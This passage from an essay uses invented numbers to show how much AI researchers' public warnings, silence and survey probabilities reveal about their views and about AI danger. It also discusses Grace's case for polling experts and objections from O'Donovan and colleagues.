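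In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 400 are worried about AI and 600 are not. Publicly, 120 of the worried researchers and 30 of the others warn about it. Of the 150 who warn, 120 are worried, so a warning raises the probability that the speaker is worried from 40% to 80%. Of the 850 who stay silent, 280 are worried, so silence lowers the probability only to about 33%, because most worried researchers are silent too.

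The table keeps the share of worried researchers at 40% and changes how readily people speak.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Worried who warn | Unworried who warn | Chance of worry after a warning | Chance of worry after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are risky for the speaker | 3% | 0.5% | 80% | 39% |
| The example above | 30% | 5% | 80% | 33% |
| Warnings are easy and popular | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |

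If speaking was risky in 2015, as in the first row, the fact that most researchers issued no warning was very poor evidence that they were calm, and the anonymous survey of 2016 is a much better guide to their views. Open reassurance, like Ng's, is stronger evidence of calm than silence is, because a worried researcher could have kept quiet. As warnings become easier to give, they become weaker evidence of worry, and silence becomes stronger evidence that a researcher isn't worried. A warning that is risky for the speaker therefore deserves more weight. Warnings may have become easier to give after 2023, once employers began to endorse their staff's letters.

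The calculation assumes that the listener chose the researcher before knowing what they would say, but newspapers don't choose experts that way. In a field of thousands, a reporter can find a frightened expert or a calm one, whether 40% of researchers are worried or 4%. A single quotation is therefore very weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

A researcher's worry is also far from proof that AI is dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of researchers would be worried if the danger were real and 40% would be worried if it weren't. A reader who started with a 10% probability of danger, and learned for certain that one randomly chosen researcher was worried, should raise that probability to only about 12%. Learning that other researchers were worried too should raise it further, but only to the extent that they formed their opinions independently.

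### Whether to ask experts for probabilities

The best argument for still giving expert opinion on extinction some weight, despite so many reasons to discount it, is in Grace's AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that governments act on somebody's guess in any case. Whether they speed up a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be, usually without admitting it. Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model, but where none exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

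She says researchers' guesses vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that their combined judgement could still be accurate. That depends on their errors cancelling out, which won't happen if they share the same errors.

The most serious objection to polling experts is that a single probability hides what they disagree about. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One is certain that superintelligence will arrive and thinks it has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe. The other thinks it has only a 10% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. They give the same answer but disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be, both of which a government would want to know. Dafoe and Russell made a similar complaint in 2016, when Etzioni treated experts' forecasts of when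 superintelligence would arrive as a measure of how concerned they were.

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer surveys that allow for this variety. They cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who looked for patterns in how people saw risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A median probability of catastrophe would not show that so many researchers were ambivalent.

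This objection is a good reason to ask better questions, but it doesn't refute Grace's argument. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on risks that already clearly concern people, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That advice depends on the assumption that the future risks are small or can wait, which needs a defence as much as a forecast does.

The weakness of the numbers matters more for some decisions than for others. Paying for more research on controlling AI, or making companies report serious incidents, could be sensible whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. A government considering such measures can use the surveys as they are, because it only needs to know that many informed people don't consider the danger negligible. Halting AI development would mean giving up far more, and someone who favoured it at 10% might well oppose it at 1%, so no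 existing poll can settle that choice. Grace herself says the estimates are often a reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than for acting on the exact figures.

That analysis could include a survey that splits the question up. Machine learning researchers could estimate whether dangerous systems are feasible and how they might fail, while people who study companies and governments estimate whether anyone would stop them. Each group would also give its reasons. The final probability would still be a guess, but readers could see which part of it the experts disagreed about and whether any evidence might settle the disagreement.
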